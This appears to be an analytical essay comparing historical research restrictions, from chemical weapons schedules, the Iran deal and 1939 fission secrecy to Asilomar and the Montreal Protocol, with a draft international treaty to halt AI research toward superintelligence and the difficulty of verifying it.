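A test ban is a serious obstacle to developing advanced nuclear weapons but a weak one to developing simple ones. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, and its designers were so confident in the method that they never tested a complete bomb before it was used. South Africa later built six weapons of a similar kind without a full nuclear test. Hydrogen bombs are much more complicated, and few governments would trust a new design that they had never exploded.

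### Agreements that reach into research

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans states from developing chemical weapons. A toxic chemical counts as one unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or protection against chemical attack, and its type and amount fit that purpose. This definition covers poisons not yet invented, so it avoids the difficulty the ABM Treaty had. But it depends on a state's purpose, which inspectors cannot observe directly.

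The convention therefore adds lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states have to declare. Schedule 1 contains the chemicals with the least peaceful use, including sarin, VX and mustard gas. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The amount it may make depends on the site:

| Site | Limit on Schedule 1 chemicals | Conditions |
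|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per state | 1 tonne a year, counting everything the state acquires | Declaration and inspection. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres |
| One other facility, for protective purposes | 10 kg a year | National approval, declaration and inspection |
| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | 10 kg a year each | National approval, declaration and inspection |
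| Laboratories doing research, medical or pharmaceutical work | Less than 100 g a year each | No international declaration or inspection |

These limits are meant to stop a state from building an arsenal and calling it research. They are much less useful against a small attack. About 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so 100 grams contains on the order of 10,000 lethal doses.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of controlled chemicals lag behind chemistry. They did not include the Soviet-developed Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The convention already banned using such an agent as a weapon, because it prohibits toxic chemicals intended for that purpose, but states did not have to declare small stocks of it until an amendment to Schedule 1 took effect in 2020. The convention's quantity limits also do not affect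 work that uses no chemicals. In 2022 an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, reported that its drug-discovery software had generated 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours, including VX and many compounds that appeared to be new.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran restricted research by naming the centrifuge models Iran could test. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and a better model lets a country make bomb material faster in a smaller, more easily hidden building. For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced models with uranium, the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, and it could not accumulate the enriched product. It could spin seven models without uranium, but no more than two single machines of each. It could not build or test any other model. Iran had to wait eight and a half years to test the IR-6 and IR-8 in groups of up to 30.

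A limit on centrifuges is fairly easy to check, because they are physical objects of a known type, but it does little to prevent design work on paper. Section T of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal went further for nuclear weapons themselves, prohibiting Iran, with no end date, from "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". It also covered some equipment for setting off explosives at many points at once and photographing the result. A commission of the parties could approve such equipment for non-nuclear purposes, but the ban on modelling had no exception.

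Section T of the Iran nuclear deal is one of the clearest bans on pure calculation that any state has accepted, and it was among the hardest parts of the deal to verify. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that his inspectors' tools for checking it were limited. Russia denied that the agency had any mandate to check it. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped observing the limits on centrifuge research in September 2019. Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran was gaining knowledge that could not be reversed. Engineers still know how to build an illegal centrifuge after their country dismantles it.

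Article 18 of the Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine, which opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in 1997, prohibits the "creation of human embryos for research purposes". Where national law allows research on existing embryos, such as those left over from fertility treatment, it must give them "adequate protection". Creating an embryo is a much clearer boundary than the purpose of a chemical, although researchers could still receive surplus embryos created for fertility treatment.

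About 30 states have ratified the convention, which bans creating embryos for research. Britain did not sign, and its law lets scientists create such embryos under licence. Belgium, which has a similar law, also stayed out. Germany stayed out for nearly the opposite reason, since many Germans thought the convention too permissive, especially about research on people unable to consent. The ban therefore binds mainly countries that were willing to give up creating embryos for research.

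The convention also leaves the definition of "embryo" to national law. Spain, which is a party, passed a law in 2007 that bans creating embryos solely for experiments. The same law allows researchers to transfer the nucleus of a body cell into an egg, the first step in cloning, on the view that this need not create an embryo. More recently, biologists have grown structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, without egg or sperm, and the convention does not specify whether these count as embryos.

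### How a draft treaty defines restricted AI research

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could tell from a research proposal whether it would lead to such a system. Their draft treaty therefore forbids earlier steps, and it presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on training without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

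- methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
- methods of spreading training over many sites, or of fitting it under the treaty's limits, that would help developers escape monitoring
- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body that sorts this work into prohibited and monitored research could also redefine the categories as the field changed. This is meant to avoid repeating the "currently consisting of" problem. However, the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, so either could block a new restriction on a method in which it was ahead.

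Where research is prohibited, states must not fund, teach, publish or host it. These bans cover work that crosses borders, such as when a company in one country has an employee in a second country who uses chips in a third.

The nearest precedent that Scher and colleagues offer for such a boundary is a domestic US law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the Act, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works privately and has never seen a government document. Officials then decide case by case what the rule covers. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop it from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. After 80 years, it is still unsettled whether the rule is compatible with freedom of speech.

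The draft exempts narrow AI built for particular applications, but only if the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. This condition is easier to apply to some kinds of research than others.

### Three test cases

A way to train language models with a third of the computing would clearly fall under the first category, but smaller discoveries are harder to classify. A 5 percent saving is hardly dramatic, yet 23 such savings in succession would more than triple efficiency. The commentary on Article VIII says the prohibition should cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, while the article itself covers only significant or dramatic gains. Progress could continue in small steps if officials followed the article, but following the commentary would require them to regulate a large part of ordinary machine learning.

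The exemption for particular applications has a similar weakness. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from a 2017 paper by Google researchers working mainly on machine translation. Under a rule like Article VIII, an official reviewing the project in advance could reasonably have approved it as application-specific. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Reviewers would need a way to withdraw permission once a result turned out to be general, but by then the researchers might already have shared it.

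A faster AI chip is easier to classify. Engineers can measure its speed and power consumption, and the draft restricts improvements in either. It is harder to decide which chips count as AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates them from others, and their definition includes hardware designed for another purpose if someone can adapt it to AI, as first happened with graphics processors for video games. A finer manufacturing process for phone chips could also help a company make better AI chips, so the rule might slow progress across much of the computer industry. It would probably cover most of the work it was meant to restrict, but it would also place a heavy burden on other users.

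The third case is a safety technique that also makes AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the technique partly to make AI safer, and it also made chatbots far more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size that lacked this training.

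Article VIII makes no exception for safety research. The technical body could put a safety technique in the monitored category, but if it prohibited everything that raised capability, it might also stop the work that would allow the halt to end. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions include a strong field of safety research with a record of success over several years. Exempting anything called safety research would create the opposite problem, since developers could describe much of their ordinary work that way.

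### A large training run as the visible event

These cases support the objection that general-purpose research has no clear boundary. Goertzel and Pitt made a similar point about AGI in 2012, and Scher and colleagues partly concede it, saying that their definition of AI may be too broad because it could include harmless programs such as spellcheckers. But if the treaty covered only machine learning, researchers might develop a different approach and continue toward superintelligence.

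One reply is that states need not define exactly which research is forbidden if they can prohibit an event that the research depends on. An agreement could restrict large training runs much as a nuclear test ban prohibits explosions, because researchers often cannot be sure that a new method works for the most capable models until someone trains one with it. The draft would ban runs above a set size and require approval for those in a range below it. Developers in that range could use only methods from an approved list, so finding an unlisted method in use would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

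The comparison with nuclear tests is useful but imperfect. A nuclear test destroys the device and leaves its designers with data, whereas a training run produces the dangerous model itself, in a form that people can copy. Other states would therefore have to detect a violation before the run ended. AI companies can also learn a good deal without large runs by training series of small models to predict how a large one will perform, as they already do, much as weapons laboratories use simulations and records of past explosions.

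A developer can get better results from a finished model without further training by giving it more time to work on each problem or by writing better instructions for it. A ban on large training runs would miss these improvements, which could add considerably to what existing models can do. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques such as prompting, which leave the model's internal numbers unchanged, but its commentary includes better algorithms for running models among the advances that states would have to prohibit.

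Better algorithms would weaken a cap on training compute over time, whereas the physics of a nuclear explosion is fixed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft treaty sets the threshold for illegal training runs at 100 times the threshold for runs that need approval. If that rate continued, a model that required an illegal run when the treaty began would require one too small to need approval a little over four years later.

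## The number of people able to do the work

A lasting halt would have to apply to researchers as well as their computers. This is easier when few people have the skill to carry the restricted research forward. In a small field, most researchers know one another, publish in the same journals and depend on the same funders. Anyone proposing a halt can speak to every important group within weeks. An editor or a grant committee can hold up much of the work, and outsiders may notice when a well-known scientist stops publishing or changes jobs.

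Full compliance is also more likely in a small field, as it is among a small number of states, because fewer people might refuse. If each research group independently had a 98 percent chance of honouring a halt, the chance that all did so would be about 90 percent with 5 groups but only 36 percent with 50.

A group can refuse without being reckless. If every group judges for itself whether a result is safe to publish, the most optimistic group in effect decides for everyone, even if it is wrong. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It is worst for secrets, because a single group can reveal them by publishing. But a halt on experiments can still work despite a few defectors if they make little progress alone.

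### Fission physics in 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. In such a reaction, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split more nuclei. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used private papers and interviews to piece together what followed.

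News that uranium could undergo fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough neutrons to cause another, and nobody had yet measured how many it released. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, and Szilard by assuming the worst.

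On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also investigating whether fission releases neutrons. He said that it might become necessary to withhold results, and that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris about his fission work, without mentioning secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

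Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then wanted to delay publication and outvoted Fermi, who asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French article arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons per fission, which mattered most, was still unpublished.

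The campaign spread quickly because the field was small. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Joliot-Curie's collaborator Hans Halban, cabled a proposal to Paris. Laboratories would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. A rival group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, saw nearly every important American physics paper, so he could put newcomers in touch with the organisers.

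Only the French had not agreed. They thought a bomb was many years away and that nuclear power would come first, and they needed to publish before anyone else to raise money for it. They had heard of the plan only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. They also doubted that privately shared copies of papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. A news agency had wrongly credited the Washington group with discovering the neutrons first, so the Americans already seemed to be leaking results.

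Joliot-Curie cabled that he would publish. On 7 April his group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which appeared on 22 April. The article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. The Columbia group gave up and published too. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, points out that the prospect of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939. The idea was therefore already public when the French published their measurement, but the measurement led officials to pay for research.

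A second attempt, in 1940, worked much better. The war had already silenced fission researchers in Britain, France and Germany, but not in the United States. The American government declined to act, and an admiral at a meeting of its uranium committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard withheld his paper on how to build a reactor. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he complied after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, made the same request. In May Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, now called plutonium.

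On 15 June two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step of Turner's process without seeing its connection with fission. Even in a field this small, good scientists could reveal something dangerous without realising it.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun writing to journal editors. He proposed that a committee read every fission paper, pass the sensitive ones to a few trusted scientists, and publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American fission publication without government help. A paper on element 94, or plutonium, reached the *Physical Review* in January 1941 but appeared only after the war (APS News, 2024). The journal's editor, John Tate, sent the president of the American Physical Society a list of 18 nuclear letters and articles to give him a last chance to stop their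 publication.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee and protected authors' claims to priority. The military situation had also changed by June 1940, when the German army was defeating France and the competing French group had fled. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

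German scientists later measured carbon for themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker has questioned this, because another German physicist had traced the error to impurities and the army still thought pure graphite too expensive.

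American silence about nuclear research was itself a clue that the United States was building a bomb. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, found that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's profile of Flerov, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Flerov had co-discovered a new kind of fission in 1940, and the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb, according to a recollection by Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's scientific head, quoted on the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books. Spies probably mattered more than the silence did. The Wilson Center, which publishes translated Soviet documents, credits both intelligence reports and pressure from scientists for the small programme that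 Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943.

Secrecy also weakens over time because censors can hold back papers but can't stop trained outsiders from working out the same ideas for themselves. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts how physicists at the University of Pennsylvania did this after World War II, using an official report on the atomic bomb project to infer information that was still secret. By early 1946 they had compiled their seminar notes into a book manuscript.

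### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 Paul Berg's group asked biologists to stop certain experiments, not to conceal results. Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned in 1971 to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other biologists objected. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found an easy way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria, and biologists in many laboratories wanted to use it. Scientists at a conference that June voted to raise the dangers with the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to form a committee.

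Eleven scientists signed the committee's letter, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, a discoverer of the structure of DNA. Several of them led the field, so they were asking others to give up no more than they gave up themselves. They requested a halt to two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or for toxins
- putting DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria

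"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1974) advised caution, but not a halt, in copying animal DNA in bacteria. Paul Berg later wrote that laboratories everywhere observed its moratorium on certain other experiments, though nobody was checking.

About 150 people from more than a dozen countries, including the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, but a few lawyers and a group of journalists also attended. Many participants wanted to resume work at once and disliked the idea of rules. On the last evening the lawyers warned that a laboratory accident could lead to ruinous lawsuits, which helped change their minds. The participants graded experiments by likely danger and matched each grade with precautions, such as sealed cabinets and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They still ruled out some experiments, including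 copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

After the general halt, which lasted about seven months, funders made the new rules much firmer. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory with airlocks. Universities had to set up biosafety committees, and scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants. Companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines, although many said they would comply. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted they had copied a rat insulin gene with a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

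Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and no accident had suggested otherwise. The NIH loosened its guidelines at the start of 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed little or no special approval. It could do this safely because biologists could test for the dangers they feared on a small scale, inside sealed rooms.

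The moratorium did not restrain the Soviet weapons programme. Soviet biologists took part in the Asilomar meeting, but at about the same time their government was setting up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. Its scientists used the new genetic methods to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, one of the things Berg's committee had asked everyone to stop doing. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet weapons programme only in 1992. The informal pressures that worked on Western biologists did not affect Biopreparat's scientists, because they did not need NIH grants or articles in *Science*.

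Berg came to doubt that scientists could repeat Asilomar once so many of them worked for companies. However, biologists have recently called for a similar halt to research that could create mirror bacteria, which are organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules.

### Giving weapons scientists other work

If a government cannot rely on scientists' goodwill, it can pay them to do other work. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of its weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. The United States admitted a few under a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to Soviet experts in weapons and other high technology. It also joined the European Union, Japan and Russia to found the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. Scientists proposed civilian projects,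 foreign governments chose which to fund, and the centre paid the participants directly.

By its own count, the centre spent more than $800 million on about 2,700 projects over roughly two decades and supported more than 70,000 people. That is less than $12,000 per person, including equipment and overheads, but it was a large sum in Russia in the 1990s.

Evaluators found it hard to tell how much the money had reduced the danger. In 2001 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes, reported that the State Department relied on the institutes to identify their senior weapons scientists. Many participants worked on the projects only part time, and nobody tracked what they did the rest of the time or after a project ended, so some could have taken Western grants while still designing weapons for Russia.

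Better evidence came from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. The grants may have caused the difference, or they may have gone to scientists who already preferred working with the West. Russia withdrew from the centre in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

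### Counting AI researchers

AI research involves far more people than fission did in 1939, when only the groups in Paris and New York were doing the crucial neutron experiments. Scher gives a range from thousands to tens of millions and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. The range is so wide because it covers several different groups, for which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers these figures:

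| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to developing frontier AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The estimate of 5,000 people is based partly on lists of contributors to AI models. OpenAI named 470 people for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and Meta 559 for Llama 3. Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, each named between 168 and 199 for one model. The six lists total 2,708, and the draft treaty's estimate is higher to allow for companies that publish no such list. The estimate is rough because not all contributors have the skill to advance the research, and the lists date from 2024 and 2025.

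David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget. His figure reflects his confidence as an employer, not how many people could learn the job. Few people have run such a project because few companies can afford one, and more would gain the experience if they had the chance. DeepSeek surprised many Americans in early 2025 with a model close to the frontier, and more than half of its researchers had never studied or worked outside China, according to a Hoover Institution study.

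In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) used software to assess LinkedIn profiles and look for capable machine-learning researchers outside the well-known laboratories. Their central estimate was 1,121 among the 3.27 million employees of 403 IT consultancies, or about one in 3,000 (80 percent confidence interval: 252 to 3,165). The method is unreliable for other kinds of company. It found only nine such researchers among Anthropic's roughly 2,000 staff, which Schons and colleagues call implausibly low.

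Eight firms were invited to try a difficult three-day research task. Three did very well, and two did well enough for a conditional recommendation. So a list of famous laboratories would miss some competent teams. But even the good firms preferred to have a senior outside researcher set the goals and direct the work, which gives some support to the idea that research leaders are much scarcer than people who can carry out their plans.

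The number of people a government would have to deal with depends on what it wants to prevent. To stop a rival from assembling a secret frontier project, it might watch a few hundred experienced leaders. To slow progress generally, it would have to deal with thousands of company staff. To prevent every useful discovery, it would have to deal with tens of thousands of people in universities and small firms, and students would keep joining them during a halt lasting decades.

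Most of these people now work for companies. Eastwood reported in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* (2023) that about 70 percent of people with PhDs in AI went into industry, compared with 20 percent two decades earlier. Industry had increased its hiring of AI researchers eightfold since 2006, while university faculty numbers had stayed roughly flat. This concentration would help inspectors, who could visit a few large employers instead of hundreds of university departments.

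Researchers also move between countries. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47 percent had taken their first degree in China, but only 28 percent worked there, while 42 percent worked in the United States. The share working in China had more than doubled since 2019. Researchers can change employers just as quickly. Luan, a former OpenAI executive, took his team to Amazon from Adept, the start-up he ran, and left less than two years later, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. Such moves spread methods between companies despite confidentiality agreements. They also give many leading researchers former colleagues in other laboratories who might notice if they disappeared into a secret project.

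### Interviews, monitoring and re-employment

The draft treaty takes advantage of these small numbers. Under its Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted research or worked in neighbouring fields, and the researcher's own government could supervise. States would monitor whether those people changed jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Another version of the text, published online as *Article IX*, would have them monitor researchers' whereabouts as well. States would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

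Scher's catalogue of verification methods includes stronger measures. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices, or require some researchers to work in secure rooms without personal phones. Police could pose as recruiters for a secret project and see who accepts. Whistleblowers could receive rewards like those from the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

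Scher also suggests research into lie detection, but notes that scientists have not shown the polygraph to be reliable for screening. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 researchers were breaking the rules, and that a test caught 80 percent of violators but wrongly flagged 10 percent of everyone else. It would flag 40 violators and 4,995 innocent people. Investigators might still use a positive result as a reason to ask more questions, but governments could not fairly punish anyone based on it.

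The civil-liberties objection is that nearly everyone under surveillance would have done nothing wrong. Their past work was legal when they did it, and *Article IX* could also put them under surveillance for work in a neighbouring field that is still legal. Scher accepts that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government that already persecutes dissident scientists might welcome a treaty that required it to track them. Scher regards whistleblower schemes as much less dangerous than most of the alternatives.

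Suspicion can also drive practitioners to a rival country. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links. The government kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led its missile development.

Paying researchers to do other work is less intrusive. The draft treaty cites the Moscow centre as a precedent, and AI researchers have plenty of permitted work to move into, such as medical applications. Paying them would cost much more than paying unpaid Soviet physicists did. Replacing annual salaries of $1 million for 5,000 people would cost $5 billion a year, which large governments could afford. The auditors' difficulty would remain, because a person with a legal job can do forbidden research in the evening,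 and a new AI method may leave less evidence than a weapon.

### When AI systems do the research

All these measures assume that progress depends on scarce human skill. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project currently needs both experts and computing power, but once AI systems can replace the experts, it will need only the computing power and a copy of a capable model.

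AI systems would reduce the number of people needed well before they replaced everyone. Suppose a frontier project requires 150 experienced people and AI systems take over 80 percent of their work. If the remaining work could be divided in the same way, 30 people would be enough. A government could recruit 30 people more quietly than 150, and fewer people would know enough to report the project.

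AI companies publish measurements of how much of their work AI does, but they are judging their own products. In June 2026 Anthropic reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that its Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code it added to its software in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to ratings made by its own models. OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities, and the company aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

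Other evidence suggests that people remain hard to replace. OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's report on the announcement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the results they judged. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that choosing and interpreting experiments is harder to automate than programming them.

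In 2025, Schons and colleagues gave their three-day task to agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Every attempt scored between 30 and 40 percent, well below the best consultancies. Those models are now several generations old, so this result needs more caution than newer ones. Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow an automated laboratory.

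To keep AI research limited by the number of skilled people, a state would have to restrict AI systems that can do the research themselves. Scher suggests letting monitored chips run only approved models, and limiting code to 5 percent of a new model's training data so that the model would be poor at programming. Monitoring software raises fewer objections than monitoring people. But nobody can yet establish a reliable upper limit on what a model can do, and inspectors could not enforce the rules on chips they had not found. If companies release a model capable of AI research before an agreement begins, anyone with a copy and enough unmonitored chips could continue the work without hiring experts.

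## The money at stake

Companies employ most AI researchers and spend heavily on their work because they expect to profit from it. A treaty that stopped the research would threaten the revenue, investment and jobs that depend on it. These commercial stakes usually make a restriction harder to agree on, though occasionally they make it easier, as they did with the gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

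### How money works against a restriction

Firms that would lose money from a restriction lobby against it, and they usually have more reason to act than the people it would protect. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and be worth $30 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $9 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion. But each company could sensibly spend millions opposing the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend $30. In August 2025 American technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation of AI.

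A government may also fear that the industry will grow elsewhere. In the 1970s American consumers and regulators turned against aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), while European governments refused to follow. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) reports an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the world market as a result. A treaty removes this fear only if it binds every important producer.

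Commercial value also makes cheating more attractive. In the compliance model, a state that gained 10 from mutual restraint and 50 from an undetected breakout, and lost 30 if caught, had to face a 0.50 chance of detection to be deterred. Suppose the state must also give up trade worth 5 under the halt, which a successful cheater would keep. Restraint is then worth 5, the other payoffs are unchanged, and the required chance of detection rises to 45/80, or about 0.56.

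Governments also lose an easy way to control research when companies fund it themselves, because they cannot withhold grants that a company does not need. The US National Institutes of Health could enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines because it funded the vast majority of the projects, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By contrast, US agencies outside defence budgeted about $1.5 billion for AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion, according to a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Governments can still license companies or prosecute their managers, but that usually takes a new law, which the companies can lobby against.

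### When companies gain from a rule

Companies resist a restriction less when they can sell a substitute for the restricted product. Leading firms may even welcome a common rule, because it lets each of them stop selling the product without losing customers to the others. The rule can also keep out smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply.

Regulation sometimes helps an industry by settling what is allowed. In the 1970s the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA experiments for several months and then adopted its own safety rules. Biotechnology companies nevertheless clustered there. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes the economist Maryann Feldman's suggestion that local regulations were important to the industry's growth in the Boston area. One plausible reason is that a company could build a laboratory without fearing that the city would later close it.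 However, these rules governed how companies did the work, whereas a halt would forbid it, so companies would need another source of profit.

### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs were cheap, non-toxic gases that replaced dangerous refrigerants such as ammonia in the 1930s. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronics, and by the 1980s they were a billion-dollar-a-year product. In the mid-1970s, the American chemical company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

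In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile it asked for a delay of two or three years and warned that businesses connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

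DuPont lost much of the business anyway. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large firms followed before federal agencies acted. American factories could make far more CFCs than they could sell, and prices stayed flat after inflation for more than a decade. DuPont's chemists had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too costly. In the early 1980s new studies lowered the expected ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. DuPont later explained in a position statement that it had expected ozone loss to be gradual, leaving time to wait for the science.

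In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, much larger than anyone had predicted. The following year two DuPont specialists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. One of them believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. That September DuPont publicly supported international limits.

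The change made commercial sense. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the two main CFCs, and only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make them. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs remained on sale, so the substitutes would have a market only if governments created one. Most users could afford the substitutes because the gas was a tiny part of the cost of their equipment. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFC, a substitute ten times as expensive would add $9 to its price.

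In the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, industrialised countries agreed to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. DuPont preferred this to the faster phase-out it feared American regulators would impose. Its support also depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage.

In early March 1988 DuPont still maintained that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", as quoted in the campaign paper *Du Pont*. A panel of scientists then reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

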